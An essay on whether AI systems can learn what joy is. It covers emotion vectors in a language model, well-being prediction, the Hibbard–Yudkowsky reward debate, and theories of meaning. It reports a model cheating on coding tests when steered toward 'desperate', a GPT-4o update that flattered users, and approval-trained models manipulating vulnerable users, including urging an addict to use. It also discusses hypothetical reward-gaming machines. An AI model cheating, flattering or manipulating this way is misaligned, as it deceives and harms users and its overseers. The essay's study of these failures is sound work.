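The vectors respond to more than emotion words. The vector for "happy" became active when a user wrote that her daughter had taken her first steps, although she named no feeling. In another test, a user wrote that he had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and felt great because his pain was gone. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user still sounded delighted.

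Next they compared the vectors. Joy was close to excitement and sadness was close to grief, while joy and sadness pointed in partly opposite directions. The line along which the 171 vectors differed most ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this line correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of pleasantness, or valence. Positions along a second line correlated at 0.66 with arousal. As in the word ratings, valence was clearer than arousal.

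Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry particularly surprising, since even much simpler programs can find it in words. One would expect it if people organize their writing about emotions by pleasantness and intensity, and the model learns to predict that writing. The method is also limited because the model wrote the stories, so the vector for "joy" captures what the model treats as joy. If the model's concept of joy were mistaken in a way that did not show in its stories, the vector would not reveal the mistake.

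### The preference experiment

A model could represent joy and grief accurately but make no use of the difference. To test this, the researchers described 64 activities, some attractive, some dull and some harmful. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players receive. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data in tables scored 1,374, and helping to cheat old people of their savings scored 583.

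The model tended to prefer activities that activated pleasant emotion vectors. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated at 0.71 with an activity's score, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74. These correlations didn't show that the vectors influenced the model's preferences, so the researchers tested this with a technique they call steering. They added an emotion vector to the model's internal activity while it read the descriptions of half the activities, then had the model choose again.

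Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points. Steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. In chess, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

By this formula, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time if it gained 212 points, and about 15 per cent of the time if it lost 303. The researchers tried 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector had been linked with preferred activities at the start, the more steering with it raised an activity's score (the correlation was 0.85).

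So the model has connected pleasant emotions with being chosen, which is part of what people understand by "pleasant". It could have learned this from text, because people in stories and letters usually choose what they expect to enjoy. The finding fits Byrnes's sense of valence, which is closer to motivation than to pleasure. But it does not show that the model enjoyed anything, since someone choosing a restaurant for her employer may also pick the one whose reviewers sound most delighted without feeling anything about the food.

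The vectors also affected behaviour with no obvious connection to emotion words. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, it cheated about 70 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it most strongly towards "desperate", compared with about 5 per cent when they steered it equally hard in the opposite direction. In one example, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

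Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions", and say these "do not imply that LLMs [large language models] have any subjective experience of emotions". They did not investigate whether a model could feel anything. They also describe some differences from human emotion. A man who has just had terrible news stays sad while he reads a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. The same vectors are active for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. This suggests that they work more like an author's knowledge of her characters than like a mood, although the researchers may have missed a more lasting state.

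### Images and human feedback

Few of these models learned from text alone. GPT-4's training included images, and Gemini's included photographs, charts and videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can also examine images. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned to predict only text, but people then trained GPT-3.5 further by writing good answers or judging the model's own. A person who picks the kinder of two answers is drawing on her feelings, so she may teach the model something that was not in the text.

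Xu and colleagues think human feedback made little difference to their results, because developers usually penalize changes that take a model too far from what it learned from text. This is reasonable, but the companies do not publish enough detail to check it. A small change could also matter a great deal for a few words.

Sofroniew's team had better access, and compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier version that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The activity of the emotion vectors was similar in both, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. The two versions also had similar preferences, except that the finished model was less willing to do harmful things. Training as an assistant made the vectors for gloomy emotions more active and those for exuberant ones less active, but most of the structure was already there. The researchers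 used vectors from the finished model to examine both versions, so they could not tell whether the earlier one represented some emotions differently.

Images do not seem necessary for learning valence, since GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 without them and GPT-4 scored only 0.93 with them. In Chlapanis and colleagues' results, two sizes of the model Qwen3 were also closer to people than the versions that take images, both in the ratings and in the two experiments with abstract words. Other differences in training may explain this, but it gives no reason to think that adding images would bring models closer to people.

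### Predicting how satisfied people are

A model that rates the word "joy" correctly may still judge a particular person's happiness poorly. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B received details such as each person's income, health, education, job and country, and predicted that person's life satisfaction on a scale that goes up to 10. All four models had been trained as assistants, and at least GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 also accept images.

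The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical formula. The researchers say the 0.43-point gap between the formula and the worst model is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married. However, the comparison unfairly favoured the formula, because the researchers had fitted it to other answers from the same survey, while the models had to rely on their earlier training.

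The errors were largest for the people least satisfied with their lives. The formula had the same weakness, because any method designed to keep its average error small will avoid extreme guesses. The language models had it more strongly. A government that used one to decide who needed help would underestimate how miserable the most miserable people were.

The models also misjudged what goes with a satisfied life:

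| Circumstance | What the models did, compared with the survey |
|---|---|
| Income | Gave it too little weight |
| Feeling free to choose | Gave it too little weight |
| Education | Gave it too much weight (all except Claude) |
| Valuing democracy | Gave it too much weight |
| Unemployment and poor health | Made them look even worse than they were |

Once the researchers allowed for income, marriage and work, educated people in the survey were only slightly more satisfied than others, if at all. But people often write about education as a mark of success, so someone who learned about life from newspapers and graduation speeches might make the same mistakes about it.

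After allowing for people's circumstances, national levels of satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They missed the high satisfaction that people report in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and greatly understated how dissatisfied people were in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. The models also gave income the same weight everywhere, although it made more difference to people in poorer countries.

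Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame the errors partly on the models' training text, much of which comes from rich, English-speaking countries. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which supports this explanation, although Claude's national errors showed little of this pattern.

The researchers also suspect that models rely on similarities between words instead of understanding what makes people satisfied. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers about invented facts. In one case, one version of the papers claimed that hearing unicorn voices raised life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowered it, and another version claimed the reverse. The models then made predictions for five new descriptions that changed gradually from one to the other. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA changed gradually too, and reversed when the papers'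 claims were reversed. Claude's predictions moved slightly in the same direction, but not significantly.

This shows that three of the models generalised from text they had been given to similar cases, but people do that too. A woman who has heard that living by the sea makes people happy and living by a motorway does not may guess that living near both would make her moderately happy. The models' answers about unicorns could not be wrong, because there were no facts about unicorns to check them against. Guessing by similarity could have caused the mistake about education, but the experiment does not show that it did.

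These errors are also hard to blame on a lack of feeling, because the researchers compared the models with statistical formulas, not with people making the same guesses. An American who has felt plenty of joy and misery might also underestimate how satisfied Colombians are, or how much a small rise in income matters in Ethiopia. When the researchers gave a model findings from countries that were probably underrepresented in its training text, its predictions improved substantially, though a gap remained. Evidently the model had lacked facts about people's lives and could use them once it had them. Many of the people it misjudged probably write little online, so it would need another way to learn how they live.

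## Can a machine learn what joy is by watching people?

A machine with a camera and a microphone could learn even from people who never write online, by observing them laugh, sing and slam doors. Bill Hibbard thought a machine could learn what happiness is in this way, and then make human happiness its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such a machine would destroy the people it was meant to please. Their argument, which began on mailing lists in 2003, is still a good guide to what a machine can learn by watching people.

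### Happiness as a reward

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, such as the one against harming humans. He thought laws are always ambiguous, and imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He preferred to give machines emotions, by which he meant the values that reward or punish an animal's behaviour as it learns. Computer scientists call this kind of learning *reinforcement learning*.

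Hibbard proposed that simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the finished recognizer into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward, so that people's happiness rewarded it and their unhappiness punished it. Goertzel similarly wanted teachers to raise a machine's pleasure when it was with happy people. Hibbard also warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the machine might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted it to be more like a mother, who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

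The plan connects "happiness" to things a machine can see and hear, which Hibbard thought was a great advantage over rival proposals. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich company could define them to suit itself. In his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he granted that the institute's newer theory had removed this ambiguity, though he had other objections to it.

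Yudkowsky replied in 2003 that a drug that made everyone look blissful could meet the goal of Hibbard's machine, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard (2003) replied by email that only a very simple machine would behave like this. An intelligent one, he argued, builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. Similarly, a baby starts by valuing its mother's warmth and milk, and these simple values grow into a rich attachment to her. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered to him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a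 tape recording.

He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any definition of a value in terms of things a machine can observe. This is a fair point, and it raises a problem for both of them. A machine powerful enough to fake smiles could presumably fake other observable signs too, but if a value word has no connection to anything observable, its designers can interpret it however they like.

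### What the examples leave open

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 plan in a draft book chapter and asked whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a super-intelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake smiley faces for them.

Yudkowsky answers this question most fully in his essay *Magical Categories*, which retells a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a program to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The program then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the program had learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky had heard several versions of the story but never traced it to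 a source, and it may well be a legend. The mistake it describes is still possible whenever two properties always occur together in the examples.

He then invents a small set of labelled pictures for Hibbard's machine, and some new ones for it to classify once it is super-intelligent. The table shows how two rules would sort them.

| Pictures | Label given in training | Rule 1: smiling people | Rule 2: anything with a smile |
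|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat and a car | no | no | no |
| 1 new human smile | none | yes | yes |
| 2 new frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies and 2 nanofactories | none | no | no |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | no | yes |

Both rules fit all 11 training pictures. They differ only on the molecular smiley faces, which don't appear in the training pictures. Many other rules fit too. The training labels are consistent with all 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways of sorting the 11 new pictures. How the machine sorts them depends on its *inductive bias*, the built-in tendency of a learning program to settle on some rules rather than others.

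In an email, Yudkowsky (2006) added that a neural network the size of a galaxy could make the tank mistake, and that the mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. Everyone agrees that a super-intelligent machine could notice that a smiley face differs from a person, but there is disagreement about whether it would put them in different categories.

Hibbard (2006) replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things, and rely on this agreement to understand one another. Nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. He argued that a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do will learn to do so wherever people agree.

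The last few words matter because they exclude cases on which people have no settled view. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought over whether to end her life support. A machine could not learn what to do for her from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody there was on life support. People had to argue about new moral considerations to reach a view, and they still disagreed. A machine that could alter brains would create many more such cases.

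Hibbard now seems closer to the truth about familiar cases. Language models have learned from text alone to connect happiness with a child's first steps, even when the text doesn't mention a smile. But Yudkowsky never claimed that a machine couldn't learn such connections.

### Learning the concept and pursuing it

Suppose a machine gets one point for every smile its camera-based detector registers. It also has a model of the world that correctly predicts how happy people will be. It could build a park, which would make a thousand people happier and produce 900 smiles, or print a million posters of a smiling face, which would make nobody happier but would set off the detector a million times.

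The machine correctly predicts that the posters will make nobody happier, but it will still print them if it chooses whatever earns the most points. In the same way, a schoolboy who wants only good marks may copy his neighbour's answers even though he knows that copying isn't learning.

Whether the machine learns what happiness is and whether it pursues what it has learned are separate questions. Hibbard answers the first with his rich model of family, food and friends. He tries to answer the second with the example of a baby, who first wants milk and warmth but may come to care about her mother. That does happen in people, but nobody knows exactly how, and people also take drugs that reward them without improving anything else in their lives. A machine trained by reward might develop either way.

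Yudkowsky makes the same distinction at the end of his essay. He imagines a machine that has learned to classify every human facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. While it was weak, it would please its programmers, because that would be the only way it could get smiles. Once it was strong enough, he thinks, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

By then Hibbard had changed his plan. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that one part of the machine should keep learning to recognize happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, while another part learned how to make people happy. He told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a super-intelligent machine using the 2001 plan. The new plan is better, because people could correct the machine as the world changed. But the agreement has to come from those the machine currently recognizes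 as human, so a mistake about who is human could corrupt everything else. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might mass-produce things that said "Yes, that's happiness!"

Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that the machine should go by signs of long-term satisfaction with life, which people see in someone who is active, loved and busy with meaningful work, but not in someone whose pleasure centres are permanently on. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would aim only at what made them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say, and the whole way they live, is part of how they express their emotions.

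This greatly widens the original plan, which was about faces, voices and posture. The change is probably an improvement, but it makes the recognizer much harder to build, because a meaningful job has no particular appearance.

### Does a smile show joy?

Hibbard's plan also assumes that people's expressions show how they feel. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on this for six emotions, including happiness, in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that a smile is not a dependable sign of happiness.

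Barrett and colleagues find that facial expressions are an unreliable sign of emotion, because happy people do not always smile, and an unspecific one, because people also smile when they are angry or just being polite. How people use facial expressions also varies with the situation and the culture.

Durán and Fernández-Dols's *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021) pooled studies of six emotions to estimate how closely people's feelings match the expected facial expressions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were also counted. The strength of people's feelings correlated at 0.30 with the strength of the expected expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

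In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy disagree with the conclusion that emotions do not reliably occur with the expected expressions. They point out that the same figures are up to one and a half times the size of an average effect in social psychology. They also object that the main analyses of happiness left out studies of amusement, one of the feelings most likely to make people smile.

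Both sides have a point because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology, where many things influence what people do. But at that level, differences in feeling account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in expression, which is very little for a machine that treats the expression as the feeling.

Happiness may be easier to read from the face than the average emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Happiness was one of only three that they portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. However, actors are trying to convey emotion, so their faces may show happiness more clearly than people's faces do in everyday life.

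Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, recorded expressions closer to everyday ones. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone with a camera and describe a time they had felt each of 22 pleasant emotions. Afterwards, the speakers picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, and software identified their facial movements.

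People smiled in 89 per cent of the clips for amusement and 83 per cent of those for elation, which is probably the closest of the 22 emotions to joy. But they also smiled in 82 per cent of the clips for schadenfreude. A smile was only 21 per cent more likely in the amusement clips than in the clips as a whole, so people must have smiled in about 74 per cent of all the clips. If a machine had to guess which of the 22 emotions a clip showed, it would have about a 4.5 per cent chance of being right if it guessed amusement. Seeing a smile would raise that chance to about 5.5 per cent.

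Five of the emotions, including awe and being moved, had no distinctive facial pattern. The software could measure only some facial movements and could not detect tears, so it may have missed part of what these emotions look like. Even so, a machine rewarded for making people smile might keep telling them jokes and neglect experiences that inspire awe, such as seeing mountains.

Even pleasant and unpleasant emotions can be difficult to tell apart, though Manokara and colleagues expect this to be easier. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), speakers reported the most joy in the condition designed to make them joyful, but their faces did not show significantly less joy in the condition designed to make them angry. Perhaps they were smiling out of politeness, as people do on video calls.

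A machine can learn from other facial expressions as well as smiles. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that helped to distinguish what people felt. This supports Hibbard's view that a capable learner could do much better than a crude one. But the machine would still need to learn from some other evidence of what people felt, which in studies like these is usually what people say.

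### Wanting without liking

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. A machine could do the same without reading faces. But people sometimes choose things they do not enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that the brain has partly separate systems for *wanting* a reward and *liking* it.

His early evidence came from rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies and other apes react in much the same way. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They still seemed to like sugar, although they no longer did anything to get it.

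Wanting can also increase without any increase in liking. Electrically stimulating one brain region made rats eat greedily, but they showed no more signs of liking the food and, if anything, more signs of disgust. Mice bred to have extra dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward without seeming to like it any better. In people, drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine can set off compulsive gambling.

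The best evidence against relying on choices comes from facial expressions. A rat's reactions to taste are probably more dependable than human smiles, because people sometimes smile just to be polite. The reactions also change when the liking should change. For example, a rat that has been sick after drinking sugar solution gapes at it the next time. But these reactions do not prove that the rat consciously enjoys anything, which is why Berridge often puts "liking" in quotation marks.

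If he is right, a machine that learned only from people's choices would learn what they want, which may not bring them joy. It would classify a man who watches short videos until two in the morning as having a very good time, even if he is no happier for it.

### One sweet a day

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper that the problem with choices is more general. Its title, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, gives the main result. They divide the explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function says how much she values each outcome. The planner is the method by which she turns her values into actions, including any mistakes she makes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, which is what she does in each situation:

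planner(reward) = policy

Many pairs of planner and reward give the same policy, much as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

Suppose a woman passes a bowl of sweets every day and always eats one. Here are three pairs that fit.

| Explanation | Value of eating | Value of not eating | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes sweets and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Refill the bowl |
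| She hates sweets and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value | Remove the bowl |
| She cares about neither | 0 | 0 | Eats a sweet whatever the values are | Nothing |

Watching her for another year would not show which of the three pairs is true, because they all make the same predictions about everything she will ever do, including that she will go on eating one sweet a day. But a machine designed to help her would need to know.

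Most people would dismiss the second explanation as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that telling the machine to choose the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A programmer who has a program that reproduces the woman's behaviour needs only a few more lines to turn it into any of the three explanations. For the third, the programmer sets every value to zero and uses the whole program as the planner. For the first, the programmer gives a value of 1 to whatever the program does and adds a planner that always takes the higher value. Reversing all the signs in the first gives the second. So none of the three can be much more complicated than the simplest possible explanation.

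The truth may well be more complicated than all three. Perhaps the woman would rather not eat sweets, so eating one is worth −1 to her, but seeing the bowl gives her a craving that adds 2 at the moment of choice. She then eats as if the sweet were worth 1, which is much like wanting without liking. This explanation has to include both her values and her weakness, so a machine that selects the simplest explanation will tend to reject it.

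The proof does not rule out machines learning what people value. People often work out one another's preferences correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share assumptions about how values lead to behaviour. For example, they assume that someone who curses herself after eating a sweet probably regrets eating it. A machine would need such assumptions too, and it could not get them from observing behaviour alone.

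Facial expressions do not solve this problem. A smile is also part of the woman's behaviour, and an observer who did not assume that people smile when they are pleased could explain it in as many ways as her eating. The assumption is fairly good, but the observer has to get it from somewhere. A human observer can get it partly from knowing what she feels when she herself smiles.

### What people's values are about

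A sister wants her brother, who has moved abroad, to be happy. He writes her cheerful letters. If someone told her that he was miserable and that a friend was writing the letters for him, she would be horrified, because she cares about his happiness rather than the letters. She has never observed his happiness directly. It is part of her picture of the world, and she uses it to explain the letters and how he sounds on the telephone.

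The AI researcher John Wentworth generalized this in a 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that the things people value are mostly variables in their own models of the world. Statisticians call such variables *latent* because people infer them rather than observe them. To act on the sister's values, a machine has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to "my brother's happiness" in hers. Wentworth calls this a problem of pointers because her value points to something in the world through her model, and the machine has to identify what that is.

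The machine with the smile detector shows why this matters. To fix it by disconnecting the detector and rewarding the machine for happiness itself, its designers would first have to find the part of its world model that represents happiness. A model that predicts human behaviour very well might not contain anything that matches the human idea of happiness. It might have separate variables for wanting, liking and how long a good mood lasts, and the sister has never thought about which of these she wants for her brother.

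A person's model of the world could also be wrong. People once wanted to keep their four humours in balance, but the humours don't exist, so a machine would have to work out that these people wanted to be healthy. Unlike "humours", "joy" probably refers to something real, because something makes people laugh and sing. But if joy turned out to be several different things, the machine would have to choose between them, and people's past behaviour wouldn't settle the matter because they had never faced that choice.

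### Machines trained on faces and pulses

Several groups have built small systems that learn from people's reactions, though none of them aimed at joy in general. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor measured the finger pulse of people driving a simulated car. This pulse gets weaker when the body prepares for danger. One program learned to predict the reaction from the view through the windscreen. A second program, which was learning to drive, received the prediction as part of its reward, and it learned faster and crashed less. So a bodily signal can help a machine that has no body, but this signal was closer to fear than to joy, and it supplemented an ordinary reward for driving well.

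The same researchers and a colleague later trained a program to predict when people would smile as they explored a virtual world, then rewarded a machine for going where the program predicted smiles. This reward led the machine to explore more of the world than it otherwise would have, which is useful, but the machine did nothing to make anyone smile.

EMPATHIC, which Yuchen Cui and colleagues described in 2020, learned from people's faces as they watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and sometimes hit obstacles. The viewers' pay depended on how well the taxi did, so the researchers knew what the viewers wanted and could check the system's answers. The system could often infer from the viewers' reactions which events were good and which were bad. It also learned something from the faces of people watching a robot sort objects. Nobody could check the answers in the same way for a system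 meant to learn what joy is.

By 2025 much of the work had moved to language models, and the reactions used for training had become less bodily. A system called RLVER trained a model to talk to simulated users, with their emotion scores as the reward. Each simulated user was a language model that reported its score as the conversation went on. The trained model's result on a test of emotional support rose from about 13 to 79 out of 100. It had clearly learned to do what raised the score, but the test also used simulated users, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would comfort a real person.

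Julia Santaniello and colleagues recorded blood flow in the brains of 25 people in connection with a robot and two video games, then trained programs to judge from the recordings how well the machine was performing. The programs were only moderately good at telling good performance from bad, and worse at distinguishing three levels. Brain signals are currently much harder to interpret than smiles, though they may be harder to fake.

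Two other results from about the same time bear on Yudkowsky's second question, whether a machine pursues what it has learned or only the signal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after people complained that it flattered them. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. Users evidently liked flattering answers when they received them, though many did not want a model that flattered them.

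Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that language models trained on approval from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to manipulate, even when these were only 2 per cent of the total, and treated the others normally. One model encouraged a recovering drug addict to take a small dose. A model has to distinguish the two kinds of user to target only one of them, so a poor understanding of people doesn't explain the manipulation. The models used their information about users to get approval.

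Reading faces is also still difficult in practice. In 2026, Manokara and colleagues checked their software against a trained human coder, who spent about 200 hours on 264 clips. The software agreed acceptably with the coder on only 10 of the 25 facial movements it was designed to detect. Smiling was one of the 10. With only one coder, the researchers could not rule out that the coder had made some of the mistakes, but they discarded the other 15 movements. A machine that used this software to watch for joy would have to do without those movements too.

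## Would such a system mean what we mean by joy?

A language model can learn a good deal about joy from text, and a machine with a camera can learn something about it from faces. Whether either would mean what people mean by "joy" depends on whether sharing a meaning requires using the word in the same way, referring to the same condition, or having experienced that condition. The barwoman who never drank used "drunk" as her customers did and referred to the same condition, but she had never been drunk herself. Experts disagree about how far a language model resembles her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

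### The octopus and the telegraph

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that a machine trained only on text could not learn what words mean. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

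The octopus does well while A only wants company. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

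Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate by using them:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M between a set of expressions E and a set of intentions I, so M consists of pairs (e, i). To understand an expression is to get from e to the right i. Someone who says "I'm overjoyed" usually intends to report great joy, but a woman who says it just after missing her train is probably complaining. Bender and Koller argue that a learner who has only met the expressions has no way to work out the intentions.

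Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models often give plausible answers to such questions. So the person the octopus writes to might never detect it, at least if it had as much text as a modern model. This doesn't affect the other part of the argument, that the octopus's answers would mean nothing to it even if that person never noticed.

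The case looks different for "joy". Bender and Koller say the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, but nobody could pick out joy that way. The octopus never sees A dance on the beach when she finds fresh water, yet it doesn't seem to lack feelings, because in the story it cuts the cable out of loneliness. A and B presumably write "lonely" quite often, so the octopus has both the word and the feeling. But nobody has ever said the word to it while it was lonely, as adults say "hurt" to a boy with a grazed knee.

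The octopus might still connect the word "lonely" with a feeling of its own if the word turned up mostly after the cable had been silent for days, and the next messages were unusually long. A language model, by contrast, has had vastly more talk about joy than two castaways could exchange, but perhaps it has no feeling to connect with the word.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp", although a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. Someone who knows the word has not considered all these possibilities, but she knows that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter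 delivered.

On this view, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its *conceptual role*, which is how it relates to other concepts such as payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also mention the equation f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use the equation have only a vague idea of what mass ultimately is, but they still find it meaningful.

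If meaning is mostly role, a system can learn a lot of it from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often infers where a zinc ion belongs and arranges the protein correctly around it, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

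Joy has a rich role. It tends to follow good news, people wish it for their friends, it is stronger than contentment, and it rarely lasts a week. Current models have learned much of this. The view suits "flourishing" even better. Someone who could say what counts for and against a flourishing life, and argue sensibly about the man with four thousand books, would seem to have grasped nearly all of the word's meaning.

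But Piantadosi and Hill's examples are mostly things that do not exist or whose physical form hardly matters. Anything that does the job of a stamp is a stamp, but it is much less obvious that the same holds for joy. They also do not claim that models have the whole meaning of every word. They treat reference and valence as parts of a concept's role that matter for some concepts and not for others. Valence surely matters for joy. If valence means a positive rating, models have it. If it means felt pleasantness, a model that feels nothing has only part of the role, even on Piantadosi and Hill's own account.

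Relations between words may also fit more than one thing, as the seven-word dictionary fitted both feelings and hills. A full vocabulary rules out hills, because people apologize for causing some feelings but not for causing hills. But suppose someone swapped pairs of words such as "joy" and "misery", "want" and "shun", and "good" and "bad" throughout English. Most of the connections would survive, but English is not symmetrical, so a clever reader could probably tell from the others that the words had been swapped. She would then know where "joy" belongs in the pattern, but perhaps not what the pattern is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that countless networks of concepts are coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why ours fits our world.

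### Borrowing a word from other people

In the 1970s, philosophers described a way that a speaker's words could refer to things she knows little about. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet if a speaker like him points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because he defers to people who can tell the trees apart.

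Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". The word would still have referred to a different liquid on each planet, because people had learned it around different liquids.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a man with arthritis fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. The man accepts the correction and does not reply that he meant something else by "arthritis". Burge concluded that the man had been thinking about arthritis all along, although he partly misunderstood it.

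Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to models. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Gödel proved this, not Peano, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke's words refer to Peano, even though he knows nothing of substance about him, because he has joined a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.

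A model's training text has the same history. If that history is enough, a system could refer to joy without having felt it, as long as it got the word from people who had.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that it is enough. A model would also have to belong to the speech community, and perhaps have at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They warn against asking more of models than of small children, who can use names successfully but could not explain how they do it. They leave open whether models meet even these weaker requirements.

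*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that the cases of Luke and the beech require only that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing its nature or how its reference is fixed. It does not follow that a speaker can refer without any such intention. The objection is fair, but how much it weakens the argument depends on what an intention is. A chatbot that gives up its use of a word when a user corrects it behaves rather like Burge's patient, but it might also just be continuing the text as people usually do after a correction.

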